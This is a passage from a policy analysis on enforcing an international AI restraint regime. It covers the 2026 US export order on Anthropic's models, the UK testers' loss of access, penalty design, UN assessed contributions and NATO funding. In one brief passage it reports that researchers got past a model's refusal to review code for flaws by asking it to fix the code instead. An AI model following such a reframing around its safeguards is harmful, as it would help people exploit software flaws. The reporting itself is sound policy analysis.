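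On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order cited national security without giving details. It was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

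Mondaq reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, from the two models but kept its others online. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence for "the export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the two models. Hosting the weights in Paris or Tokyo would not have avoided the restriction, because the order covered French and Japanese users wherever the computers were.

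The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so an American order could not keep foreigners from using AI to find them.

Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France in the week after the order. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that delegates had held discussions, mostly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the partners could be countries or companies. The sources did not describe any duty partners would have in return, and they did not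 expect a public statement.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

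The day after the order, a group of Australian experts and citizens asked their government to respond to what they called a unilateral suspension of allied access, in an *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026). The European Union negotiated with Anthropic for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost the offer within days of getting it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July and asked for earlier information from Washington before it did anything similar. The article's source, the head of South Korea's institute, also feared that American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

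The episode shows that a government can take an online model away from the whole world in an evening. But Anthropic could not separate the users it had to cut off from the rest, so it lost the business of both. To penalise only one defaulting state, a supplier would need to know in advance which accounts belonged to that state, including those that the state's companies hold through foreign subsidiaries or cloud resellers. Mondaq reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality.

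The case is weaker evidence of how much a cut-off hurts. The models were three days old when customers lost access, so few can have depended on them yet, and those who did could fall back on Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8. Some customers were still harmed, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its Canadian teams' loss of access. But cutting a country off from every model, after its offices had used them for years, would do far more damage than Washington did in those three weeks.

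### Britain's testers in September and October

The second case concerned a single institution, AISI, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before their release, under voluntary agreements with developers. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the older Mythos 5 in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

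Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American testers had examined them. A British official confirmed the story in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior American official explained that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, unless American testers had already finished with it.

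In October the British government announced that AISI had access again. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, and the request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was unclear from his announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph reported that the White House had restored access to unreleased models from all three companies. Narayan seemed unsure how long the arrangement would last. The Indian Express quoted him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

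Withholding models from testers has a drawback that withholding them from ordinary customers does not. AISI is one of the few bodies outside the companies that can measure what a new model can do, and a restraint regime would need such measurements to decide which models to restrict. Cutting off AISI to punish Britain would therefore weaken the regime's own ability to inspect models.

### Whether the partners had failed in a duty

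Neither episode was a penalty for anything an ally had done. The June order applied to every foreign national, so a British hospital and a Chinese software company lost access on the same terms. The government said it was concerned about a weakness that researchers at one American company had found in another's product. Anonymous sources also mentioned a fear that a China-linked group might exploit the weakness, but that, if true, would not be a complaint against Britain or Japan. Anthropic had to make promises to get the controls lifted, but allied governments did not.

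In September the American official explained that the developers were American companies, and he cited no British failing. British officials offered a different explanation, telling the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift in the American industry. The Telegraph credited October's reversal to private lobbying by Narayan and did not mention any concession.

In November's San Francisco Declaration, Britain and the other signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The terms described in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) do not make access to models depend on keeping that promise. By the end of 2026, Washington had shown that it could withdraw access, but partners got no extra protection against losing it by helping with enforcement as they had promised.

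### Why a threat loses force when partners fear arbitrary cut-offs

Being able to withdraw access quickly gives a supplier leverage, because a partner that stops helping to enforce the limits soon loses the benefit. But if the supplier also withdraws access for its own reasons, helping no longer guarantees access, and the partner has less reason to help.

The participation condition can include this. Let a be the chance that the supplier cuts off a year's access however well the member behaves. A member that does its duty then expects access worth (1 − a)V, and one that shirks expects (1 − a)(1 − q)V. The condition becomes

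(1 − a)qV + b ≥ c.

In the earlier example, access was worth $3 billion a year and shirking saved a net $1.1 billion, so the other members had to discover and punish at least 37% of defaults. If a is 0.25, the minimum rises to 49%.

Arbitrary cut-offs have a larger effect by giving the country a reason to build a substitute. Suppose a fallback system would cost $0.3 billion a year and be worth $1.5 billion in any year when the country had no access. If a is 0.1, the fallback is worth an average of only $0.15 billion a year to a country that complies, so the country will not build it. If a is 0.25, the fallback is worth $0.375 billion a year, so the country builds it. The value of access over the best substitute then falls from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, and the members must discover and punish 98% of defaults. These figures are invented, and a government that intended to shirk might want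 a fallback anyway, but the example shows how a few arbitrary cut-offs could make an otherwise effective threat fail.

Some governments are already looking for substitutes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists a European package on technological sovereignty, a British plan for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and Singapore's use of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European allies were also building their own defence AI while they pressed Washington for access. The June order cannot have prompted all of these projects, because Latin America's Latam-GPT, another of RUSI's examples, dates from February, and large projects take more than a few weeks to plan. But the order probably made them easier to justify to finance ministries.

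Giving partners the model weights would remove their fear of being cut off, but also most of the supplier's leverage. The supplier could instead transfer an old model and keep the new ones online. A year-old model usually has a free equivalent already, so handing one over would give up little leverage, and the partner would know that its offices could keep running even if Washington cut off online access. The supplier would have to leave out models with unusual abilities in hacking or biology, where free models may be further behind.

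The supplier could also limit its own discretion. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded parties have. The US government has not publicly answered these questions. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that its framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in October, and that it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A regime could publish the grounds for cutting a member off and require 90 days' notice for any reason other than default. It would need an exception for emergencies, such as the theft of a model, with a short time limit so that an emergency suspension could not become a permanent ban.

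The promise would have to come from the supplier's government. Anthropic's offer to the EU lasted only until the Commerce Department intervened. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners who received their most capable cyber models, according to CNBC's sources, cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House said participation was voluntary.

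### Delay, lower limits, then suspension

A supplier whose only penalty is to cut off all access will often leave a small breach unpunished, because full suspension is too costly a response. API access allows smaller penalties. The last column below continues the invented example of a country whose access is worth $3 billion a year.

| Step | What the supplier does | Loss to the member ($ billion a year) |
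|---|---|---|
| Delay | Gives the member new models six months late | 0.6 |
| Lower limits | Keeps the delay and halves the amount the member can use | 1.2 |
| Suspension | Stops everything except protected uses | 2.4 |

Delaying access to new models is the gentlest of these because the member keeps everything it already uses. ENISA faced such a delay in September, when it had access to Mythos 5 but not 5.1, although nobody imposed this as a penalty. Delay would stop working if the regime halted frontier development, since there would be no new models to hold back.

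Lowering usage limits works even when models aren't improving. A country whose usage is halved should lose less than half the value, because its government can drop the least useful work. Suppliers can easily ration a single model. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers to some plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, though that was a commercial decision.

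Phasing in penalties weakens them. If delay, lower limits and suspension each lasted four months, a member that shirked for a year would lose $1.4 billion ($0.2 billion + $0.4 billion + $0.8 billion), and the regime would have to detect and punish 79% of such defaults to make shirking unprofitable. If delay and lower limits lasted one month each and suspension lasted the other ten, the member would lose $2.15 billion and the required share would drop to 51%. A month gives a government enough time to correct an honest mistake, such as a backlog of unanswered smuggling reports, but not to profit much from a deliberate default. The regime could also start at a higher step for a second default. Choosing the body that decides when a member moves from one step to the next is a separate and difficult problem.

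Hospitals and cyber defenders should keep their access throughout, for the same reasons that a regime should not withhold medicines or security fixes. The June order cut off cyber defenders in allied countries along with everyone else. Safety testers like AISI should keep their access too.

Protecting these uses takes preparation, because hospitals often reach a model through another company's software, and that company's account may also serve banks and advertisers. The supplier would have to register protected users and their software companies before any default, and cap each one at its normal usage so that a government could not run its other ministries through a hospital's account.

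Cyber defence is harder to separate from what the regime is meant to stop, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. In the research behind the June order, Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems, so the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, according to Katie Moussouris, an outside expert quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. A supplier could require an agency to prove that it runs the systems it wants to test, which would rule out most attacks on other people's networks. But the agency could still find a flaw in widely used software on its own computers and exploit it elsewhere.

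Every exemption also makes the penalty smaller. In the table, the country keeps $0.6 billion under suspension, all from protected uses. If its hospitals, cyber defenders and testers received $2 billion of the $3 billion instead, suspension would cost it $1 billion a year, less than the $1.1 billion it saves by shirking.

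## Assessing each member's share and collecting it: the United Nations

A regime has to find defaulters before it can penalise them, which takes inspectors, a registry of chips and staff to run both. Its members also have to agree on how to split the costs. The United Nations has divided its costs by formula since the 1940s and calls each member's dues its assessed contributions. Most members pay what they owe, but the member with the largest share often doesn't, and as a result the UN nearly ran out of money in 2026.

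### How the General Assembly sets the dues

Article 17 of the UN Charter requires members to pay the organisation's expenses in shares that the General Assembly sets. Each of the 193 members has one vote in the Assembly, which adopts a new scale of shares every three years. The current scale, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027. A technical committee works out the shares, starting from each state's gross national income, which is the total income of its people and companies.

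1. Convert each state's income into dollars and average it. The committee uses averages over three years and over six, so that one unusual year doesn't change a state's dues much.
2. Subtract an allowance for debt if the state is poor. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Increase Diplomatic Pressure to Change the United Nations Scale*, a paper arguing for lower American dues, puts the allowance at 12.5% of the debt.
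3. Reduce the figure again if income per person is below the world average. The reduction is 80% of the gap, so a state at half the average gets 40% off.
4. Apply the limits. Every state pays at least 0.001% of the budget, no state among the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%, and nobody pays more than 22%.

A hypothetical state with an income of $100 billion and foreign debts of $40 billion would get a debt allowance of $5 billion, leaving $95 billion. If its income per person after this deduction is half the world average, the 40% reduction leaves $57 billion. The state pays as though its income were $57 billion, and richer members make up the difference.

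The 22% ceiling helps only the United States, which earns about a quarter of the world's income. China's share rose from about 15% in the previous scale to 20% as its economy grew, without anyone having to negotiate a special rate.

| State | Share of the regular budget, 2025–2027 (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 |
| China | 20.004 |
| Japan | 6.930 |
| Germany | 5.692 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991 |
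| France | 3.858 |
| Italy | 2.813 |
| Canada | 2.543 |
| South Korea | 2.349 |
| Russia | 2.094 |

These ten states owe 72% of the budget, and the other 183 members owe the rest.

The UN bills its members separately for peacekeeping, under a system that the UN's *Committee on Contributions* page dates to July 2001. Rates start from the regular scale, with discounts of up to 90% for poorer states. The five permanent members of the Security Council, which can each veto a peacekeeping mission, pay extra to cover the discounts. This raises the American share to 26.15%, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a paper by the US Congressional Research Service. The same mark-up brings China's share to about 23.8%. An AI regime could copy the principle that states with more control over enforcement should pay more for it. The draft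 treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and would have the members of its Executive Council fund the whole regular budget.

### What five states would owe for AI enforcement

Suppose every UN member joined an AI restraint regime and they divided its annual enforcement budget of $1 billion according to the regular scale.

| State | Share (%) | Yearly dues | Its place in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
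| United States | 22.000 | $220 million | Home to most of the leading developers and chip designers |
| Netherlands | 1.298 | $12.98 million | Makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need |
| Malaysia | 0.326 | $3.26 million | Imports many chips for its data centres |
| Ethiopia | 0.010 | $100,000 | Trains no frontier models |
| Tuvalu | 0.001 | $10,000 | Trains no frontier models |

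These are small sums for a government. Malaysia would probably lose far more by turning away a single large data centre than it would pay in dues. The minimum share has the odd result that Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would pay roughly a dollar per person, while the United States would pay about 65 cents.

The scale works less well for a small group. Belfield identified five places as critical to making advanced chips. One of them, Taiwan, is not a UN member and has no assessed share. If the other four (the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) divided the $1 billion in proportion to their UN shares, the United States would owe $675 million. The four could not keep the 22% ceiling, because paying 22% each would raise only 88% of the budget. A regime that began with a few chip-making states would need its own scale, and probably a higher ceiling.

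### Whether income is the right base

The Assembly's principle is that members should pay broadly according to their capacity, which income measures reasonably well. But the Netherlands' ability to limit AI is much greater than its 1.3% share, and Malaysia hosts more computing power than most countries with its income. Members might prefer to charge the states that create the danger or profit from it.

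**Compute.** A charge on chips would follow the danger more closely than a charge on income, and the registry would already hold the data. However, it would give members a reason to keep chips out of the registry. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as an Nvidia H100, a $1 billion annual budget would come to $50 per chip. No company would risk a penalty to save $50 on a chip worth about $30,000. But a government with two million chips could save up to $50 million a year by declaring only half of them, and the regime would lose track of the rest. Members would also have to decide whether Malaysia or the United States pays for an American company's chips in Malaysia.

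If shares were based on chip production, the largest bills would go to the states that lose sales when they refuse an export licence. In the ten-state shipment example, the exporter would lose 100 by enforcing the limit and then receive a larger bill for the inspectors. Its chipmakers could pass some of this on to buyers, who have few other suppliers.

**AI revenue.** Charging by AI revenue fits the argument that those who profit from AI should pay to make it safe. But a company can often choose which country it reports revenue in, and officials would have to decide how much of a search engine's income comes from AI. A developer that gives away its model weights may also earn little from a model that is as dangerous as one that earns billions.

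The Assembly tells its committee to rely strictly on "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". National income meets this standard better than AI revenue does. It also changes slowly, which makes dues predictable but is a poor fit for AI. The income figures used to set dues for 2027 end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A regime could base members' dues on both income and computing power. If Malaysia had 3% of the world's computing power, it would owe $16.6 million with the two weighted equally, instead of $3.26 million based on income alone. Income is probably the better base for most of the budget, because the regime depends on honest chip records and charging by computing power would give members a reason to underreport their chips.

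### When a state loses its vote

The Charter has one penalty specifically for unpaid dues. Under Article 19, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years. The Assembly can still let a state vote if it could not pay for reasons beyond its control.

Suppose a state's dues are $10 million a year and it pays nothing for two years. It would then owe $20 million and lose its vote. But if it pays $100,000 just before the deadline, it owes $19.9 million and keeps its vote. After that, it can pay $10 million a year and stay $19.9 million behind indefinitely, without paying interest.

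The same allowance does much more damage when a large payer uses it. On the $1 billion AI budget, Tuvalu could owe just under $20,000 without losing its vote, while the United States could owe just under $440 million, or 44% of a year's budget. A member can also cause trouble by paying late in the year, even if its debt is far below the limit.

The penalty also matters less to a great power. A permanent member of the Security Council that loses its Assembly vote keeps its vote and veto in the Council, where the UN makes its binding decisions on peace and security. It would lose its vote on the budget and the scale of dues, which matter to a large payer. But most Assembly resolutions are recommendations that a great power can ignore with or without a vote.

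Most of the states that fall under the rule owe small amounts. The UN's *Letter dated 13 January 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025) listed ten members over the limit, and its *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025) listed four. The Assembly then let Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe vote until the end of its 80th session, in September 2026, after the UN's budget committee agreed that they had failed to pay for reasons beyond their control. At the rates in the scale, regular dues for 2026 come to about $35,000 for Sao Tome and about $620,000 for Bolivia, and the American bill is more than a thousand times Bolivia's.

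### The Soviet Union, France and a year without votes

The first serious test of Article 19 involved two permanent members of the Security Council. In 1956 the General Assembly sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt after the Suez crisis, and in 1960 the UN sent a larger one to the Congo. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. The Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council could authorise such forces and decide how to pay for them, so the Assembly could not divide their costs among the members.

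The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In its July 1962 opinion, *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the Court decided by nine votes to five that the costs of both forces were expenses of the organisation under Article 17. It reasoned that the Security Council's responsibility for peace was primary but not exclusive, and that spending to fulfil the UN's purposes was a UN expense. In December the Assembly accepted the opinion, but the Soviet Union and France still did not pay.

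By the time the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union owed more than two years' dues, and France passed the same two-year limit in January 1965. The United States argued that both countries lost their votes automatically. The Soviet Union replied that the Assembly would first have to decide the matter by a two-thirds majority. Many delegates feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN if it lost its vote.

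The Assembly avoided the question by not voting. It approved only what nobody objected to, and delegates filled seats on the Security Council by telling the Assembly's president in private whom they preferred. In February 1965, Albania forced one vote on whether to return to normal procedure. The Americans allowed the vote, treating it as a procedural matter that did not affect Article 19.

That August the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that the United States would no longer insist on applying Article 19 in this case. He added that if other members could refuse to pay for activities they opposed, the United States reserved the right to do the same. In September the Assembly agreed not to apply the rule to the debts for the two forces, and asked for voluntary contributions to cover the shortfall.

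Letting the debt pass may have been the Assembly's better choice at the time, and not just a sign of weakness. If it had taken away the Soviet vote and the Soviet Union had left, the UN would have lost one of the two powers whose cooperation it most needed, over a debt that other members could cover. But the decision also showed every large payer that the UN would give up money it was owed to avoid losing a large member.

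An AI regime could have a similar dispute if some members thought an enforcement action went too far. For example, if the regime disrupted a data centre in a non-member state, a member that considered this illegal might refuse to pay for it, as the Soviet Union refused to pay for the Congo force. The treaty could prevent some of these arguments by listing the activities that every member must fund, and by stating whether a member that doesn't pay loses its rights automatically or only after a vote.

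### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

The UN's spokesperson confirmed that the United States paid none of its dues in 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). By the end of September 2025, members owed the regular budget $1.87 billion, including $1.5 billion owed by the United States, the UN reported. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned governments in a letter that the organisation was "risking financial collapse" (CP24, 2026). The United States paid about $160 million in February, less than 5% of what it owed, according to Reuters (2026).

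The UN's accounting rules made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit unspent money against members' next dues, even if it had never received that money. Suppose it billed members for 100 but collected and spent only 80. It would have to treat the missing 20 as a saving and reduce the next bill to 80. If a fifth of that bill also went unpaid, it would have only 64 to spend. At the end of June 2026, the Assembly's budget committee agreed to end the practice, a decision the UN called a landmark.

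This brought in no cash. The UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, told reporters that the UN would have no cash left after August, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years, and China still owed about $430 million of its $635 million bill. China paid in September, so it did not come close to losing its vote, but the UN had to wait eight months for full payment of a bill that makes up a fifth of its income.

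GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* reports that in April the United States made its payments conditional on cost cuts and changes to reduce China's influence in the UN. China's mission replied that the "root cause" of the crisis was the largest contributor's unpaid dues. The Assembly's resolution on the scale urges members to pay "without imposing conditions", but a member that withholds its dues can ignore that too.

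American law also adds to the debt. In 1994, Congress capped US payments for peacekeeping at 25% of the total, but the UN now charges the US 26.15%. On the $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget for 2026–2027, the cap leaves nearly $59 million a year unpaid, even if Washington pays everything Congress allows.

Conditions like these have worked before. In 1999, Congress offered to pay much of what the United States owed in unpaid UN dues if the UN lowered the ceiling on any one member's share of the budget from 25% to 22%. The General Assembly did so in December 2000. The American businessman Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the shortfall in the first year, and other states have paid more ever since.

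In August 2026, Eugene Chen, a former UN official, warned that the United States would probably lose its vote in January if it paid nothing more, The Jerusalem Post reported. In September, the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million towards peacekeeping. A UN spokesperson said that the United States was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*.

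By a rough calculation, the United States stayed just below the Article 19 limit. Its dues for 2025 and 2026 come to about $1.6 billion for the regular budget and perhaps $2.8 billion for peacekeeping, which puts the limit at around $4.4 billion. At the end of September it owed $4.26 billion, according to Legis1. Without that month's payments it would have owed about $5.1 billion.

This suggests that Article 19 puts some pressure on members to pay, since Washington paid about enough to keep its vote. But an American official had tied payment to UN reform, so keeping the vote may not have been the main reason Washington paid. Either way, most of the debt remained unpaid.

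*India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (Business Standard, 2026) reports the latest totals, which India's delegate gave to the Assembly's budget committee in October. Members owed $4.1 billion for peacekeeping and $1.46 billion to the regular budget, with one state owing over 90% of the regular budget debt. By the end of September, 141 members had paid their regular dues in full, up from 136 a year earlier. Most members therefore pay what the formula assigns them without much trouble, but the budget still falls short when one member owes so much of it.

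### Planning for a large member that doesn't pay

Article 17 legally obliges every member to pay, from Tuvalu to the United States. But that duty does not secure payment from a member when punishing it would do the organisation too much harm. This would be an even greater problem for an AI regime, because the United States and China would owe 42% of its budget under the UN scale and also supply most of the AI access it could withhold. If the United States did not pay its dues, other members could not cut it off from American models.

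One solution is to depend less on the largest payers. Sweden's prime minister Olof Palme suggested in 1985 that no state should pay more than about a tenth of the UN's budget. With a 10% ceiling on the current scale, the United States and China would together pay 20%, and everyone else's dues would rise by 38%. The Netherlands would owe about $17.9 million of the $1 billion AI budget instead of $12.98 million. The other states' finance ministries would object, but the inspectors could keep working if either large payer stopped paying. A lower ceiling would also weaken a large payer's claim to decide how the regime spends its money.

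A larger reserve would help too. According to its assessment notice, the UN set its working capital fund at $250 million for 2025, enough to cover about 26 days of the 2026 budget. To operate for a full year without American or Chinese dues, the AI regime would need a reserve of $420 million.

Members could build that reserve by depositing two years' dues when they join. The deposit would cover the whole debt that a rule like Article 19 allows, and the regime could draw on it as soon as a payment was late. The United States would have to deposit $440 million. It might agree to this more readily at the start, when it wants other states to sign, than it would agree to pay off an old debt later. Congress would have to approve the money before the treaty took effect, since it controls the budget and a president's promise to pay does not bind it.

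If a great power stopped paying, these measures would give the other members time to find the money elsewhere or cut the budget in an orderly way, though they would not force it to resume. Inspectors would not have to stop work in August because a payment due in January had not arrived.

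## Common budgets or national spending targets: NATO

The United Nations bills its members for work its own staff do. An AI regime would also need work that only governments can do, such as searching cargo or prosecuting smugglers. NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, handles the two kinds of work separately. Its members pay into a small common budget by formula, and nearly all also promise to spend a certain share of gross domestic product (GDP) on their own defence.

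### What the members pay for together

NATO's common funding is split among three budgets. The civil budget pays to run the headquarters in Brussels and the military budget pays to run the command structure, as SIPRI's *NATO’s direct funding arrangements* explains. The third, the Security Investment Programme, pays for construction and communications systems that serve the whole alliance. The members set a ceiling for each budget by consensus, so any one of them can block an increase.

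In July 2026 NATO's members raised the total of their common budgets to as much as €6.5 billion for 2027, according to NATO (2026). *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, puts the 2025 total at about €4.6 billion. On the same day in July, the members approved a €27 billion programme of fuel depots and pipelines, including new ones in the east and south-east. A pipeline in Romania, for example, would supply American and German forces as well as Romanian ones, so Romania would have little reason to pay for all of it.

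The cost shares start from national income but are far from proportional to it. By a rough calculation from NATO's July 2026 figures, the American economy is about 52% of the members' combined GDP, yet the United States pays about 14.9% of the common budgets. Part of the difference comes from bargaining. In 2019, under pressure from President Trump, the allies cut the American share from about 22% to about 16%, the same as Germany's, and most European members and Canada agreed to pay more.

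These sums are tiny next to what governments spend on their own forces. NATO's annual report for 2025 estimates the members' core defence spending at more than $1.4 trillion. Common funding came to about $5.2 billion, or less than 0.4% of that.

### From 2% to 5%

NATO's defence ministers first agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence, according to NATO (2026). National leaders adopted it in 2014, at a summit in Wales held after Russia annexed Crimea, and made it a minimum in 2023. At The Hague in June 2025, they replaced it with a target of 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence, such as troops and weapons. Up to 1.5% can go to related purposes, such as defending computer networks, protecting infrastructure and supporting the arms industry.

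Members also promised to submit annual plans showing a credible path to the 3.5%, and they will review the commitment in 2029. Spain negotiated an exemption. Article 3 of NATO's founding treaty obliges members to maintain their ability to resist attack but gives no spending figure. The percentages are political promises, and the leaders set no penalty for missing them.

The July 2026 summit in Ankara did not change the targets. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), leaders said they were delivering on the Hague commitment. They also pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine in 2026 and at least as much in 2027. In November, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, asked the countries that were behind for a credible plan to reach 5%, ideally before 2035, according to EFE's *Rutte insta a aliados a intentar alcanzar el objetivo del 5 %* (2026).

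The table gives some of NATO's estimates of core defence spending in 2026, as reported in *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026).

| Member | Core defence spending, 2026 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 5.10 |
| Latvia | 4.92 |
| Poland | 4.68 |
| Greece | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.17 |
| Germany | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 2.56 |
| France | 2.22 |
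| Italy | 2.10 |
| Belgium | 2.00 |

The European members and Canada together spend about 2.53%, so most of them still have a long way to go to reach 3.5%.

### How the two methods compare

| | Common funding | National spending targets |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Members owe agreed shares of a budget they have all approved | A political promise with no set penalty |
| Size in 2025 | About $5 billion | More than $1.4 trillion |
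| Who controls the money | All members jointly | Each government |
| Evidence of shirking | A missing payment | A low percentage, which the member calculates itself |
| Whom the spending serves | Mostly the group | The spender first, and the group where their interests overlap |

A member can miss a spending target for some time before the others find out. Each country's defence ministry reports its own current and expected spending to NATO under a common definition (NATO, 2025). As of March 2026, every member with armed forces appeared to have spent at least 2% of GDP on defence in 2025. The German broadcaster DW noted that ten of them had reported between 2.00% and 2.05%.

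By July, NATO had figures based on actual spending instead of plans. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that Albania had spent 1.48%, Slovenia 1.57% and Czechia 1.86%. All three were among the ten members that had reported just over 2% in March.

A ministry may plan a purchase and fail to complete it by December, so the shortfall doesn't prove that anyone lied. But the other members learned of it more than six months after the year ended, whereas they would notice a missing payment to the common budget soon after it was due. Slovenia has since revised its 2026 budget to reach 2.03%, according to Slovenske novice's *Kajzer*.

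A spending target also counts money that does little for the other members. Greece spends heavily on defence largely because of its rivalry with Turkey, which is also in NATO. The United States counts what it spends on its forces in the Pacific. NATO partly corrects for this by giving each member "capability targets", which set out the forces it should be able to provide. The 3.5% is supposed to pay for those forces.

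### Why the largest members might pay more than their share

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) assumes that each country acts in its own interest and that an alliance's defence is at least partly a public good, which benefits every member regardless of who pays for it. It concludes that an alliance will spend too little on defence and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share.

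Suppose two allies can buy missile batteries that protect them both and cost 22 each. The larger ally values the first battery at 50, the second at 40, the third at 30, the fourth at 20 and the fifth at 10. The smaller ally has half the income and values each battery half as much.

The larger ally buys three batteries, because a fourth would cost 22 and be worth only 20 to it. The smaller country would have bought one if it had no ally, but once three are in place, another is worth only 10 to it, so it buys none. The larger ally therefore pays the whole bill, though it has only two-thirds of their combined income. The two countries also end up with too few batteries, because a fourth would be worth 30 to them together, which is more than it would cost.

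Splitting the cost of every battery two to one would solve both problems. The larger ally would pay about 14.7 for each and the smaller about 7.3, so both would want a fourth battery and neither would want a fifth. This is a good argument for common funding, but it works this well here because the cost shares match how much each ally values the batteries. Real governments have a reason to understate how much they value a shared defence, because doing so would lower their bills.

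To test their theory on NATO, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked its members by the size of their economies and by the share of income they spent on defence in 1964. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share. They also used data from the United Nations.

Portugal was an exception, spending 7.7% of its income on defence. Looking back at the study, Zeckhauser explained that Portugal still controlled its colonies, so its spending brought it private benefits. He also noted that the largest ally could press smaller ones to spend more, and that such pressure would work better when the sums were small. Economists later extended the model to cover spending that produces both private and shared benefits.

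The original pattern did not last. *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action* (Kwon, 1998) found that the model, which predicted contributions to international organisations mainly from economic size, had lost its predictive power by the 1970s. In 2026, the five NATO members that spend the largest shares of GDP all have much smaller economies than Germany or Britain. The United States still accounts for a somewhat larger share of the alliance's military spending than of its GDP, at about 57% and 52%.

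In an AI regime, too, a small country that felt threatened might do more than a rich one that thought the danger was remote.

### What raised spending after 2014

The 2% target seems to have had little effect at first. Eight years after defence ministers agreed on it, only three members met it. The 2008 financial crisis put pressure on budgets in the meantime, so the target may have prevented some cuts. The effect of the 2014 pledge is hard to separate from that of Russia's annexation of Crimea, which happened the same year.

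The effect of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is easier to study, because members had already promised to spend 2% of GDP. CSIS calculates that the European members and Canada increased their spending by 33% after inflation between 2014 and 2022, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025. That is an average of about 3.6% a year before the invasion and 15% a year after it. The promise had not changed, so it cannot explain why spending grew four times as fast. The number of members spending at least 2% rose from seven in 2022 to 28 in 2025, on the revised figures.

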